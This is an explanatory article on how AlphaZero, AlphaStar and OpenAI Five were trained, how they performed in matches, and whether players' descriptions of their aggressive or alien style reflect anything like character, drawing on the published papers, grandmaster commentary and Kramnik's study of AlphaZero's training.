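# The perceived playing style of AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, and whether it amounts to character

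## How the three systems were trained and how much human play they saw

AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are computer programs that reached professional level or better at their games between 2017 and 2019. DeepMind, a London company, built AlphaZero for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, built OpenAI Five for the video game Dota 2. All three gained much of their strength by playing enormous numbers of games against versions of themselves. Strong players who faced them or studied their games tended to describe their style as they would a person's, calling it aggressive, alien or uncompromising.

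Whether these descriptions of style point to anything like character depends partly on how the systems learned to play. A program that copies people picks up some of their habits, which a program trained only to pursue a score does not acquire by imitation. The three systems differ a great deal in how much they copied people, though all have a reputation for being self-taught.

### The games

In chess, both players see the whole board, and a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Human players have long judged positions partly by adding up the customary values of the pieces, and conventional chess programs do the same but add many hand-tuned terms.

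Valve released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five play on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, collects gold by killing enemies and spends it on items that make the hero stronger. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. It wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base, usually after about 45 minutes.

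StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), starts with a few workers, and has to run an economy, direct an army and scout the opponent, all at once and in real time. The order in which a player makes the first buildings and units, called the build order, is roughly equivalent to an opening in chess.

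### How a program learns to play

The player in each system, usually called the agent, is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a description of the current situation and outputs a probability for each available action. This rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy. Training also produces a value estimate, which predicts the final result from the current position. For example, if a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a chess position that the agent would win 50% of the time, draw 40% and lose 10% has a value of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

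All three systems used reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a system's parameters to raise a number called the reward. The simplest reward is the result of the game. The agent plays, and training then makes actions more probable if they turned out better than the value estimate had predicted, and less probable if they turned out worse. AlphaZero achieves the same result differently. Before each move, it looks ahead through possible continuations (tree search), and training shifts the policy towards the moves that the search favoured.

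OpenAI Five takes about 20,000 actions in a game of Dota 2, so a reward given only at the end does little to show which actions mattered. Developers can add points for events along the way, such as destroying a building, and the total is called a shaped reward. This speeds up learning, but the agent then learns to collect the points as well as to win.

In self-play, the agent learns from games against current or past copies of itself, so it always has an opponent near its own strength and needs no human partner. The games are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each copy is rewarded for exploiting the other's weaknesses. A known flaw is that training can go in circles without the agent improving, which DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock is succeeded by one that favours paper, then one that favours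 scissors, then one that favours rock again. The usual remedy is to keep old versions as opponents.

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of human games. At each recorded moment, the network predicts what the human player did next, and training makes the player's actual action more probable, without rewarding winning. The resulting network plays much like a blend of the people in the recordings, with both their good and bad habits. The original AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began this way. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero.

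### AlphaZero: the rules and nothing else

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a chess network that started from random parameters, so its first games were close to random legal moves. Training took about nine hours and 44 million games, a speed made possible by 5,000 specialised chips that did nothing but generate games. The only reward was the game's result, scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The network played both sides of every training game with its latest parameters and never faced older versions of itself. The researchers measured its strength against Stockfish, the conventional program that had won the 2016 computer championship, but used none of Stockfish's games for training.

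Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of chess that they built into AlphaZero. The program used the rules to look ahead and to recognise the end of a game. The layout of the network's inputs and outputs matched the board's grid and the ways in which pieces move. The researchers used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of random variation in the program's choices during training, and they scored games that ran on too long as draws. AlphaZero had no table of piece values, library of openings or database of solved endgames, all of which Stockfish used.

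The same team trained separate networks for shogi and Go, and in December 2018 it published a fuller account in *Science*. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes the learning as happening "without domain-specific human knowledge or data". That description is accurate for chess. People chose the reward, the network design and the search method, and those choices can affect how a program plays, but none of them contains an example of a person playing chess.

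The researchers also looked at the twelve openings that people play most often, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and found that AlphaZero had discovered all of them in self-play and used them frequently. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so where its play matches human practice, it is probably because both discovered something about chess itself.

### OpenAI Five: no human games, but plenty of human advice

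OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with about 180 days of actual training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the system as five copies of one network, each controlling one hero. In 80 per cent of training games the latest version played itself. In the other 20 per cent it played older versions, more often those it did not yet beat reliably, so that it would not lose the ability to counter strategies that recent versions had stopped using.

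While OpenAI Five was training, Valve kept updating the game and the developers kept giving the agent control of more of it, so the developers changed the network more than twenty times without restarting its training. The version that professionals played in the summer of 2018 was an early stage of the system that beat the world champions the next spring, and it controlled less of the game.

Berner and colleagues state that OpenAI Five trained "without any human gameplay data", but note one exception in a footnote. A script bought each hero's items according to a fixed schedule. During training, the script randomly removed some items from the schedule and added others, so that the agent would get used to opponents with different equipment. It drew the additions from statistics on what people usually buy for that hero. No other part of the system relied on data from human games. The purchase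 statistics don't cover where to move, whom to attack or when to retreat, and nothing in training pushed the policy to reproduce them.

Human judgement influenced OpenAI Five's training more than human play did, though. The developers wrote the shaped reward once, at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with Dota 2. It gave points for things that players generally agree are good, such as gaining resources and killing enemies. The reward therefore reflected a human opinion about good play, although it was not a record of how humans played.

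Scripts also made several decisions that a human player would make. Besides buying items, they set the order in which each hero improved its abilities, chose which items a hero kept ready for use, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the hero. Most of this scripting remained because the project had begun with a small set of learned actions and added to it gradually, and by the time the agent was beating everyone, the developers saw no need to have it learn the rest. The scripts followed human custom. For example, human teams leave shared purchases such as wards, which reveal parts of the map, to their poorest members, so the script assigned them to the heroes that the network predicted would end the game poorest. The developers thank Michael Cohen, among others, for Dota 2 guides and builds.

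Human teams take great care over picking heroes before the game. OpenAI Five's picks were based on its own predictions, though its item purchases were based on human advice. The developers had the trained network predict the winner for each of the 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams from its pool of 17 heroes, and a simple program then made each pick on the assumption that the opponent would reply as well as possible. The movement and fighting, which are most of what spectators notice, came from self-play under the shaped reward.

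### AlphaStar: human play at every stage

AlphaStar came in two main versions, both of which began by imitating human players. DeepMind's January post, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes the first, which played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map and faced two professionals in December 2018. The second played all three races on StarCraft II's public ladder in 2019, with stricter limits on how fast it could act and a camera view similar to a human player's.

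Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the second version of AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained one network for each race to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent of the ladder. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won at a much higher rating. Without ever having practised against an opponent or received a reward, the networks ranked above 84 per cent of human players on the ladder.

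The next stage was reinforcement learning, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Human play continued to influence training to the end, partly through a penalty. At each step, the training procedure compared the probabilities that the current policy gave to the possible actions with those that the original imitating network would have given, and it penalised the agent for the difference. This difference was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. An agent could drift away from human choices only where doing so won enough games to outweigh the penalty.

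The other device used whole strategies from human games. The researchers summarized a human game as the first 20 buildings and units the player made, plus a record of everything that appeared during the game. They gave the agent this summary as an input and paid it extra reward for following it. For the build order, the reward depended on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions were needed to turn the agent's sequence into the human one. For the rest, it depended on how many entries differed between the two records. Each extra reward was active a quarter of the time, and agents also trained without any target. On the ladder they had no target and could choose their own openings.

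AlphaStar trained against opponents in what DeepMind called a league. Over 44 days, twelve agents trained side by side and added almost 900 frozen copies of themselves to the league. The three main agents, one for each race, spent about a third of their games on plain self-play and most of the rest against these copies, especially those that still beat them. The other nine agents were trained to find weaknesses. Many of these were reset to the imitating network's parameters after adding a copy to the league, so human play continued to influence training through the opponents too.

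Some of AlphaStar's habits in controlling the game came from human play. The first version averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional it faced, and DeepMind attributed this partly to its initial training on human recordings. The second version could select groups of units anywhere on the map more freely than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to exploit this advantage, and they attribute that to its initial training on human play as well.

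All this machinery was meant to help AlphaStar explore. It has around 10^26 possible actions at each step and makes thousands of choices before it learns whether it has won. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units might do better with aircraft, but it has to build them and then handle them well before they help, and its clumsy first attempts lose games. Human recordings already contain the full sequence, which an agent experimenting at random will almost never find.

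Vinyals and colleagues measured what the human data contributed by training agents with and without its various parts. They used a simplified setup with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, only main agents, and a shorter training run. They rated each agent over 11,000 games on the Elo scale used in chess, where a side rated 200 higher can expect to score about three quarters of the points. A bot that never does anything is rated zero.

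| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the human strategy summaries | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent finished well below the easiest opponent that ships with the game. An agent that started from the imitator and then trained only to win gained just 84 points over imitation alone. The penalty added another 380 and the strategy summaries another 140. Starting from human play helped a lot, but 520 of the 604 points that reinforcement learning added to imitation appeared only when training kept pulling the agent back towards what people do.

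The experiment tested only one training budget and one exploration method, so it doesn't show whether a longer run or a better method could have learned StarCraft II from scratch. "Without imitation" is fully accurate for AlphaZero and nearly accurate for OpenAI Five, but the AlphaStar that people watched did learn by imitating human play.

This particularly affects how to read comments on AlphaStar, because habits that look human may simply be copied from the recordings. The origin of strange-looking habits is harder to determine. They may have emerged in the league despite the penalty, but they could also come from the recordings, since most of those were of players well below professional standard, and a move that startles a professional could be fairly common among weaker players.

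### Match results

The conditions of these matches varied more than a reader would guess from the scores. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero and Stockfish each had one minute per move. In the match reported in the *Science* paper, each had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on hardware like that used in the computer championship.

OpenAI Five played a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items. It lost both of its games at The International, the game's main tournament, in August 2018, and beat OG, the reigning world champions, in April 2019. Berner and colleagues record a 2–0 win over OG in a best-of-three, with games of 38 and 21 minutes, though some press reports give the result as two wins in three. Later that month the system played 7,257 games against the public over four days and won 99.4 per cent of them, although that figure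 counts 3,140 games that the human side abandoned.

AlphaStar's two professional opponents were Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a Zerg specialist who had to play Protoss, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players. In those matches the program read the positions of all visible units directly from the game, without having to move a camera. MaNa then beat a prototype that did have to move a camera and had trained for only seven days. The final version played 30 games with each race on the ladder, under anonymous accounts.

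| Match | Date | Games | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero v Stockfish | 2017 | 100 | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish | published December 2018 | 1,000 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| OpenAI Five v OG | 13 April 2019 | 2 | 2 wins |
| AlphaStar v TLO | December 2018 | 5 | 5 wins |
| AlphaStar v MaNa | 19 December 2018 | 5 | 5 wins |
| AlphaStar (camera prototype) v MaNa | by January 2019 | 1 | 1 loss |
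| AlphaStar (final version) on the public ladder | 2019 | 90 | 61 wins; rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

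## What players and commentators said, and which games they had seen

The words players used for these systems describe different things. "Aggressive" describes how readily a player takes risks, such as giving something up or starting a fight. "Alien" describes how far the play is from human habit. "Ruthless" and "uncompromising" describe motive, since they suggest a player who could have held back and chose not to. Words about motive come closest to describing character, so it matters who used them. It also matters which games each speaker had seen, because the first AlphaZero games DeepMind published were a small, flattering selection of its play.

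### AlphaZero

DeepMind released its first paper on AlphaZero, which included ten games, on 5 December 2017, during a London tournament attended by many of the world's best players. Peter Heine Nielsen, a Danish grandmaster and longtime assistant to the world champion Magnus Carlsen, read the paper and played through the games. He told Klein, in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, that he had long wondered how chess would look if "a superior species landed on earth" and showed people how it played, and that he now knew. The Norwegian grandmaster Jon Ludvig Hammer, who also had only those ten games to judge from, called it "insane attacking chess", but he credited the program with a profound understanding of quiet positions too.

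In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers collected first reactions from eight of the players in London. Michael Adams had looked at two games and thought they "looked really spectacular". Most of the others talked about the score and the hardware and hardly mentioned style. Ian Nepomniachtchi expected AlphaZero and the best conventional programs to suggest similar moves in most situations. If he was right, anything distinctive about AlphaZero shows only in the minority of positions where strong players disagree.

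The word "alien" comes from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and a strong chess player himself. He said at a conference in California that week that AlphaZero played neither like a human nor like a program but in "a third, almost alien, way", according to MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero's "Alien" Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI*. As examples, he cited AlphaZero's startling decisions to offer a bishop and a queen for a positional advantage in one case and to move its queen into the corner of the board in another. The last of the ten published games contains a similar queen move, 26.Qh1, to what a chess column in The Spectator called "possibly the worst square on the board". A year later Hassabis described another game as "like chess from another planet". AlphaZero sacrificed seven pawns in that game, according to McGourty (2018), *AlphaZero really is that good*.

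Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, wrote in a December 2018 editorial for *Science* that he was pleased to find that AlphaZero had "a dynamic, open style like my own". He recalled the conventional expectation that machines would approach perfection through endless dry manoeuvring and draws. AlphaZero instead put the activity of its pieces ahead of their number, and chose positions that "to my eye looked risky and aggressive". AlphaZero was probably running much less risk than a person would in the same positions. A sacrifice is a gamble for a player who can't tell whether it works, but AlphaZero lost only six of its thousand games against Stockfish in the 2018 match.

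Kasparov also argued that conventional programs reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers, while AlphaZero programs itself, and so "its style reflects the truth". If he is right, any player that got good enough would end up with the same style, so we can learn about chess from it but very little about AlphaZero. However, the design choices that people made for AlphaZero could favour one kind of position over another. Most experts also believe chess is a draw with perfect play, as Silver and colleagues note. If so, many positions offer several moves that keep the draw, and the truth about the game doesn't determine which one a player chooses.

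The people who knew AlphaZero's chess best outside DeepMind were Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a women's international master. The preface to their book, *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), introduces AlphaZero as "a powerful attacker" that then had only ten published games. They went on to study thousands, according to *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* paper. They could also ask the developers to run test games and positions for them.

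In an interview with Pai (2019), Sadler said that AlphaZero often pushes the pawn in front of its rook all the way to h6, next to the enemy king. The pawn takes away the king's escape squares for the rest of the game, and AlphaZero can then sacrifice material to open lines towards the king. Sadler had always treated this kind of restriction as useful if it happened to come up, but AlphaZero made it the "centrepiece of its strategy". He thinks that human styles differ in much the same way. Every top player knows thousands of positions, but players differ in which ones they consider important.

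Sadler and Regan did not find AlphaZero especially alien. They write that much of its play matches what people have worked out over the past 200 years and that it "feels intuitive to humans". Sadler also spoke of a "very human sense of consistent purpose". When Pai asked which player it most resembled, they named five, with Kasparov first. Sadler also saw close parallels with Mikhail Botvinnik, a champion of the 1950s who liked to close the centre of the board before playing on the sides. Keene (2019), in a review also titled *Game changer*, mentions only Kasparov, describes the style as "aggressive, sacrificial" and illustrates it with one of the original ten games.

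"Alien" and "human" can both be fair, because the speakers were comparing AlphaZero with different things. Hassabis was thinking of single moves that a human master would hardly consider. Sadler was comparing its plans with those of conventional programs, which he said "can drift" when a position has no solution they can calculate. The shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu, whom Silver and colleagues quote, is closer to Hassabis. He noted that AlphaZero moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory and apparently into danger, yet stayed in control.

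### AlphaStar

DeepMind published the best-known remarks about AlphaStar in two posts of its own. In the January 2019 post, TLO said that the program "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head". MaNa was struck by "a very human style of gameplay I wouldn't have expected". He added that the match had made him realise how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. AlphaStar may have looked human to him without reacting to pressure as a person would.

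MaNa was also impressed that AlphaStar used different strategies in almost every game. This was partly because DeepMind chose a different network from the league for each of the five games. It had also given the agents in the league different goals in training, such as beating a particular rival or building more of a certain unit. Some of the variety MaNa saw therefore came from differences between the agents.

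By October 2019 the players were describing the final version. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional, said that AlphaStar had the reflexes and speed of the best professionals but "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". He thought that training in a league had produced play that was "unimaginably unusual". TLO found its control excellent and precise, but said that it "doesn't feel superhuman" and that playing it felt like a real game of StarCraft. MaNa said that the agent had developed its strategies "differently from the human players", and that he could still spot weaknesses. The version he had called very human was an earlier one, so he had not necessarily changed his mind.

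These witnesses are well informed but not independent. DeepMind thanks all three for advice and guidance, and lists TLO as a member of the AlphaStar team. He had helped set the limits on how fast the final version could act, so he was partly judging his own work when he called its play fair. DeepMind published the replays of all the ladder games, but it did not link Kelazhur's comment to particular games.

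None of the three called AlphaStar aggressive. TLO praised its judgement of when to fight and when to pull back, which is close to the opposite of aggression. Nearly all their descriptions compare its play with how humans usually play, and they disagree about how different it was.

Sadler and Regan noticed a possible likeness between AlphaStar and AlphaZero. They had written that AlphaZero moves a piece elsewhere as soon as the piece has served its purpose, without waiting for the opponent to chase it away. They told Pai that they heard a commentator say the same of AlphaStar's units during DeepMind's broadcast in January 2019. Neither plays StarCraft, and the habit may simply be good play in both games.

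### OpenAI Five

In August 2018 OpenAI Five played an exhibition in San Francisco against five strong players, most of them former professionals turned commentators. The program won the first two games in 21 and 24 minutes. The online audience chose its heroes for the third game and, deliberately or not, gave it a very poor team, so the humans won easily. Three of the players spoke to PC Gamer afterwards for *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, and their comments about its attacks fit the two games it won.

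The player Fogged said that human teams walk up to an enemy and wonder whether they are the stronger side, whereas the program "would just instantly start attacking". Merlini had not expected its heroes to "dive" so much, which in Dota 2 means chasing an enemy into range of the enemy's defensive towers. One of them did this to him almost as soon as the game began. PC Gamer adds that the humans made some good attacks but could not cope when the program's five heroes acted together.

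Fogged thought the program attacked at once because it would "just instantly know" which side was stronger. If so, what looked like boldness was mostly quick and accurate assessment. Merlini pointed out that the program also never had to work out whether its target was real, because the match rules excluded illusions, which are false copies of a hero. A human player with the same certainty might also hesitate less.

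After losing to OpenAI Five in April 2019, OG said less about the program's style than its reputation might suggest. Their captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, thought OG had the first game won and admitted the second was "rough". He talked mainly about splitting up the program's heroes and exploiting their flaws. The phrase "aggressive from the get-go" is the reporter's, from The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros*, and describes how the program killed a hero in the first seconds of the match.

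OpenAI Five's early buybacks drew attention. A dead hero normally has to wait before returning to the game, but the player can pay gold to bring it back at once, and people tend to save this for emergencies. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who wrote about the match on his blog, suggested that OpenAI Five might have shown the value of buying back earlier, though he thought it might also have been "just playing weird". He quotes N0tail as saying that OG would start to win very reliably if they could play 50 games against the program. N0tail thought it had weaknesses in how it dealt with vision, the parts of the map that each team can see.

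### Words about motive

None of these players and commentators called a system ruthless or uncompromising. The closest was the PC Gamer reporter, who summed up the interviews by writing that much of what the players described was the program's lack of hesitation and fear. The players quoted talked about how quickly it attacked and how unusual that was. "Uncompromising" may be a fair summary of constant, immediate attacks, but it also suggests something about motive, which the players did not mention.

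Sadler did describe AlphaZero as if it had intentions. He said that its pieces swarm around the enemy king "with purpose and power", and he told Pai that it "knows exactly the way it wants to play". These remarks are mainly about consistency. AlphaZero's moves fit together over a long stretch of a game and follow the same themes in many kinds of position, while a conventional program's moves may not. Readers can check this in the games without deciding whether AlphaZero wants anything, and the remarks don't imply a harsh attitude to opponents.

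People also talked about programs this way before any of them taught themselves. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Doggers he regretted that expensive machine learning would end the days of hundreds of chess programs with "their own individual quirks and personalities". He meant programs that hobbyists had largely written by hand.

Grandmasters said much less about style when they watched language models play. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, held an exhibition chess tournament between general-purpose language models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, compared Grok to a club player who has memorised opening theory and knows nothing else. This is a recognisable type of person, but Carlsen was describing incompetence, and a playing style is harder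 to see when most of a player's choices are mistakes.

### The games that DeepMind released

The ten games in the 2017 paper are all AlphaZero wins. AlphaZero drew 72 of the 100 games in the match, so a random ten would have contained about three wins and seven draws. Silver and colleagues call the ten "example games" and do not claim that they are typical. But the public had no others for a year, and the first descriptions of AlphaZero's style are based on them.

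The ten games are also less varied than they look. AlphaZero played White in eight, and six of those began with the Queen's Indian Defence. In four of the six, AlphaZero gave up a pawn early by advancing it to d5, and three of those four reached the same position after White's eleventh move. A good part of the early evidence that AlphaZero favoured sacrifices therefore came from repeated use of one opening idea.

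DeepMind released many more games in December 2018. McGourty counts 110 from the new thousand-game match and 100 from another match in which the programs had to start from assigned openings. For the first time the public could see AlphaZero draw and even lose. DeepMind had asked Sadler to go through the new games and choose twenty "good ones", as he told Pai, and his favourites came first in each set. His selection suits readers who want to enjoy or learn from the games, but a random sample would better show how AlphaZero usually plays, since even the drawn game he picked for one of his videos was wild.

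Some of the most admired games also began in positions that AlphaZero would not have chosen. One of Sadler's videos covers a game with a series of sacrifices in the Leningrad Dutch, a sharp opening that the match organisers had prescribed. According to Regan, AlphaZero often opened quietly when it could choose, and then built up its attack. The games with prescribed openings are still useful evidence, because they show how the program played in positions it would normally have avoided. Sadler, who had studied many such games, thought that it imposed its style on them too.

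The choice of opponent is harder to correct for, because all the released chess games were against Stockfish. In 2017 Stockfish was also playing under a handicap. Romstad complained to Doggers that it had too little memory for the number of processors it was using, and that a fixed minute per move made its time management useless. The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave noticed that Stockfish rated its position as fine for some 20 moves while AlphaZero was already winning, and then Stockfish's position quickly collapsed.

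A slow attack works well against an opponent that doesn't see it coming, and the winner then looks bold and far-sighted. An opponent that saw the danger sooner might have defended in time and drawn, and the game would not have been among those published in 2017. Regan made a related point to Pai, attributing the excitement of the match to a clash of styles, "a great attacker against a great defender". A program that defends patiently gives its opponent time and room to attack.

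The 2018 match fixed most of the problems Romstad had complained about, and AlphaZero's share of wins fell from 28 per cent to 15.5 per cent. The two matches differed in several ways, so Stockfish's handicap in the first may not explain the whole drop. Sadler still found the same attacking themes in the new games, which suggests that the handicap did not create AlphaZero's style, though it may have made the style look harder to resist than it was.

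### Deep Blue's rook move

Kasparov's own match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, in May 1997 provides the standard warning about reading too much into a machine's move. Near the end of the first game, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a rook move that had no obvious point, and its operators resigned a move later. Kasparov and his team looked for a reason for the move, and are said to have concluded that the computer had calculated far enough ahead to find that the more natural moves lost as well.

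The statistician Nate Silver gave a simpler explanation in his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told him that a bug had left the program unable to settle on a move, so it chose one at random.

Some parts of this story are better supported than others. Campbell was in a position to know about the bug, although he was speaking some fifteen years later. The account of how Kasparov interpreted the move comes largely from people around him. Nate Silver's suggestion that the misreading unsettled Kasparov and helped cost him the match is conjecture. Kasparov won that game, and his complaints at the time were mostly about the second game, which he lost. Even so, the story is a good example of how easily a strong player can see deep intention in a move when he already believes his opponent is deep.

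Accounts of AlphaZero's play are less prone to this error when they rest on a pattern. A pawn's advance to h6 is hard to dismiss as a bug when it recurs in game after game. A single queen move into the corner is weaker evidence of how a program thinks, even if the move turns out to be good.

### Kramnik's test

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, later studied AlphaZero's games under much better conditions. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) saved copies of the network at several points in its training. They played the copy from 16,000 training steps against the copy from 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000. Before seeing the team's measurements, Kramnik received a random sample of 100 games from each pairing and described how the two copies differed.

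Kramnik found the first pairing the simplest. The copy from 16,000 steps valued the pieces crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges, while the copy from 32,000 steps valued them soundly. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he thought, the main change was in how the network evaluated king safety. The earlier copy rated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices too low and its own too high. By 128,000 steps the network predicted much more accurately which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a piece or pawn that the earlier copy had sacrificed, defended well and won with the extra material.

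The measurements agreed with the broad order of events. McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's value estimate from six scores that Stockfish computes for any position, including material, king safety and mobility. The weight on each score indicates how closely the estimate follows it. Material began to carry weight at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility did so at 32,000 steps and later.

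Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short sequences that win something by force, before it learned slower positional play. To follow this up, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones that are considered equal in opening theory. Two pairings of the copies then each played 1,000 games from each set.

| Pairing | Openings | Later copy won | Drawn | Later copy lost | Estimated Elo gap |
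|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 v 64,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 v 64,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 v 128,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 v 128,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later copy gained slightly more in the tactical openings in both pairings, but McGrath and colleagues call the difference marginal. Quiet openings also lead to more draws, which would shrink the gap between the copies whatever the network had learned first. If positional skill arrived later, one might expect the later copy to gain more in the quiet openings in the second pairing, but it didn't. This part of Kramnik's reading is plausible but not confirmed by these results.

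Kramnik's account of material and king safety is much better supported, and the set-up avoids several problems with the earlier testimony. Nobody picked the games for their beauty, and both players were versions of AlphaZero, so Stockfish's blind spots could not affect the result. Kramnik co-wrote the paper, so he was not an outsider, but he gave his opinion before he could fit it to the data.

Kramnik's task was easier than describing a mature style. All the copies came from the first 128,000 of a million training steps, and they differed largely in skill, which a former world champion is well placed to judge. Kramnik could say what a weaker player had failed to understand, whereas Kasparov and Sadler were trying to say what a very strong player prefers when several moves are good. No one has checked Kasparov's and Sadler's descriptions in the same way, with randomly chosen games and the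 measurements withheld.

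## Why AlphaZero's chess looked aggressive and uncompromising

AlphaZero's published method of choosing moves explains much of what Kasparov and Sadler noticed. AlphaZero did not assign fixed values to its pieces, and a loss lowered its score exactly as much as a win raised it. Many human players count material and will give up some winning chances to avoid losing, so a strong player that does neither is likely to seem reckless to them.

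### From position to move

For each position s, AlphaZero's network produces a policy p and a value estimate v, which Silver and colleagues write as (p, v) = f(s).

The search then builds a tree of continuations, one position at a time. Each pass starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches one that has not yet been evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move on the path. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), a study of a similar program's endgames, explains that the value estimate replaces the random games that older programs of this type played out to the end. Popular accounts often say mistakenly that AlphaZero plays out such games too.

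On the way down, the search always follows the move with the highest total Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions reached through that move so far. U is a bonus for moves that the policy recommends or that the search has neglected:

U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried that move, N is the total number of times it has tried any move in that position, and c is a constant. The rule comes from AlphaGo Zero, and *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) gives it in full.

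Suppose that c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. It has tried an obvious recapture 80 times, with an average value of 0.10, and the policy gives that move a probability of 0.60. The bonus is 0.60 × 10 / 81, or about 0.07, for a total of 0.17. A piece sacrifice has a probability of only 0.05, but its four visits have averaged 0.15. Its bonus is 0.05 × 10 / 5 = 0.10, so its total is 0.25 and the search tries it next. If the good results continue, the sacrifice keeps gaining visits and may overtake the recapture. If the search finds a defence, the sacrifice's average falls and the search returns to the recapture. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

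Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value estimate v with the actual result z. The second compares the policy p with π, the share of visits that the search gave each move, and is smallest when the two match. The third penalizes large values of the network's parameters θ, and k sets the strength of the penalty.

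The second term of the loss can reinforce moves that the search favours. If searches repeatedly favour pushing a pawn to h6, training raises the policy's probability for similar pushes, and later searches examine them sooner. This may partly explain why Sadler found the same themes in so many games. But no term in the loss refers to material, attack or danger.

### The price of a sacrifice

Stockfish 8, AlphaZero's opponent in 2017, evaluated positions by adding up weighted scores for features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Giving up a knight, usually valued at about three pawns, therefore lowered its score by about three pawns. Stockfish did sacrifice pieces, but only when other features made up the difference or it found a continuation that won the material back.

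AlphaZero evaluates a position by its expected result, with no fixed deduction for a missing knight. Its evaluations still largely follow material, as McGrath, Kramnik and colleagues found, because extra pieces usually help to win. But if the remaining pieces are active enough to keep the expected result the same, sacrificing a knight does not lower the evaluation.

Winning chances also don't rise evenly with each extra pawn. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) points out that a side can often hold the game when one pawn down but usually loses when two down. Going from ten pawns ahead to eleven makes no difference. A program that maximises its expected result can give back material when it is far ahead, which may look generous or careless to someone counting pieces.

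A program that relies on material can also seem to have a temperament, which in a person we might call greed. In a 2008 game against Hikaru Nakamura, the program Rybka was ahead on material in a blocked position where neither side could make progress. It avoided a draw by repetition, made a bad move to keep the game going and eventually lost. In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Dominik Klein (2022) attributes this to a misjudgement of the pawn structure.

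The two programs also combined their evaluations differently. Stockfish used minimax, which gives each move the score at the end of the line in which both sides play their best moves. AlphaZero averaged the values of the positions it had examined after a move. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because its errors partly cancel out, whereas minimax carries the largest errors back to the move under consideration. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero relied much more on its evaluation of each one.

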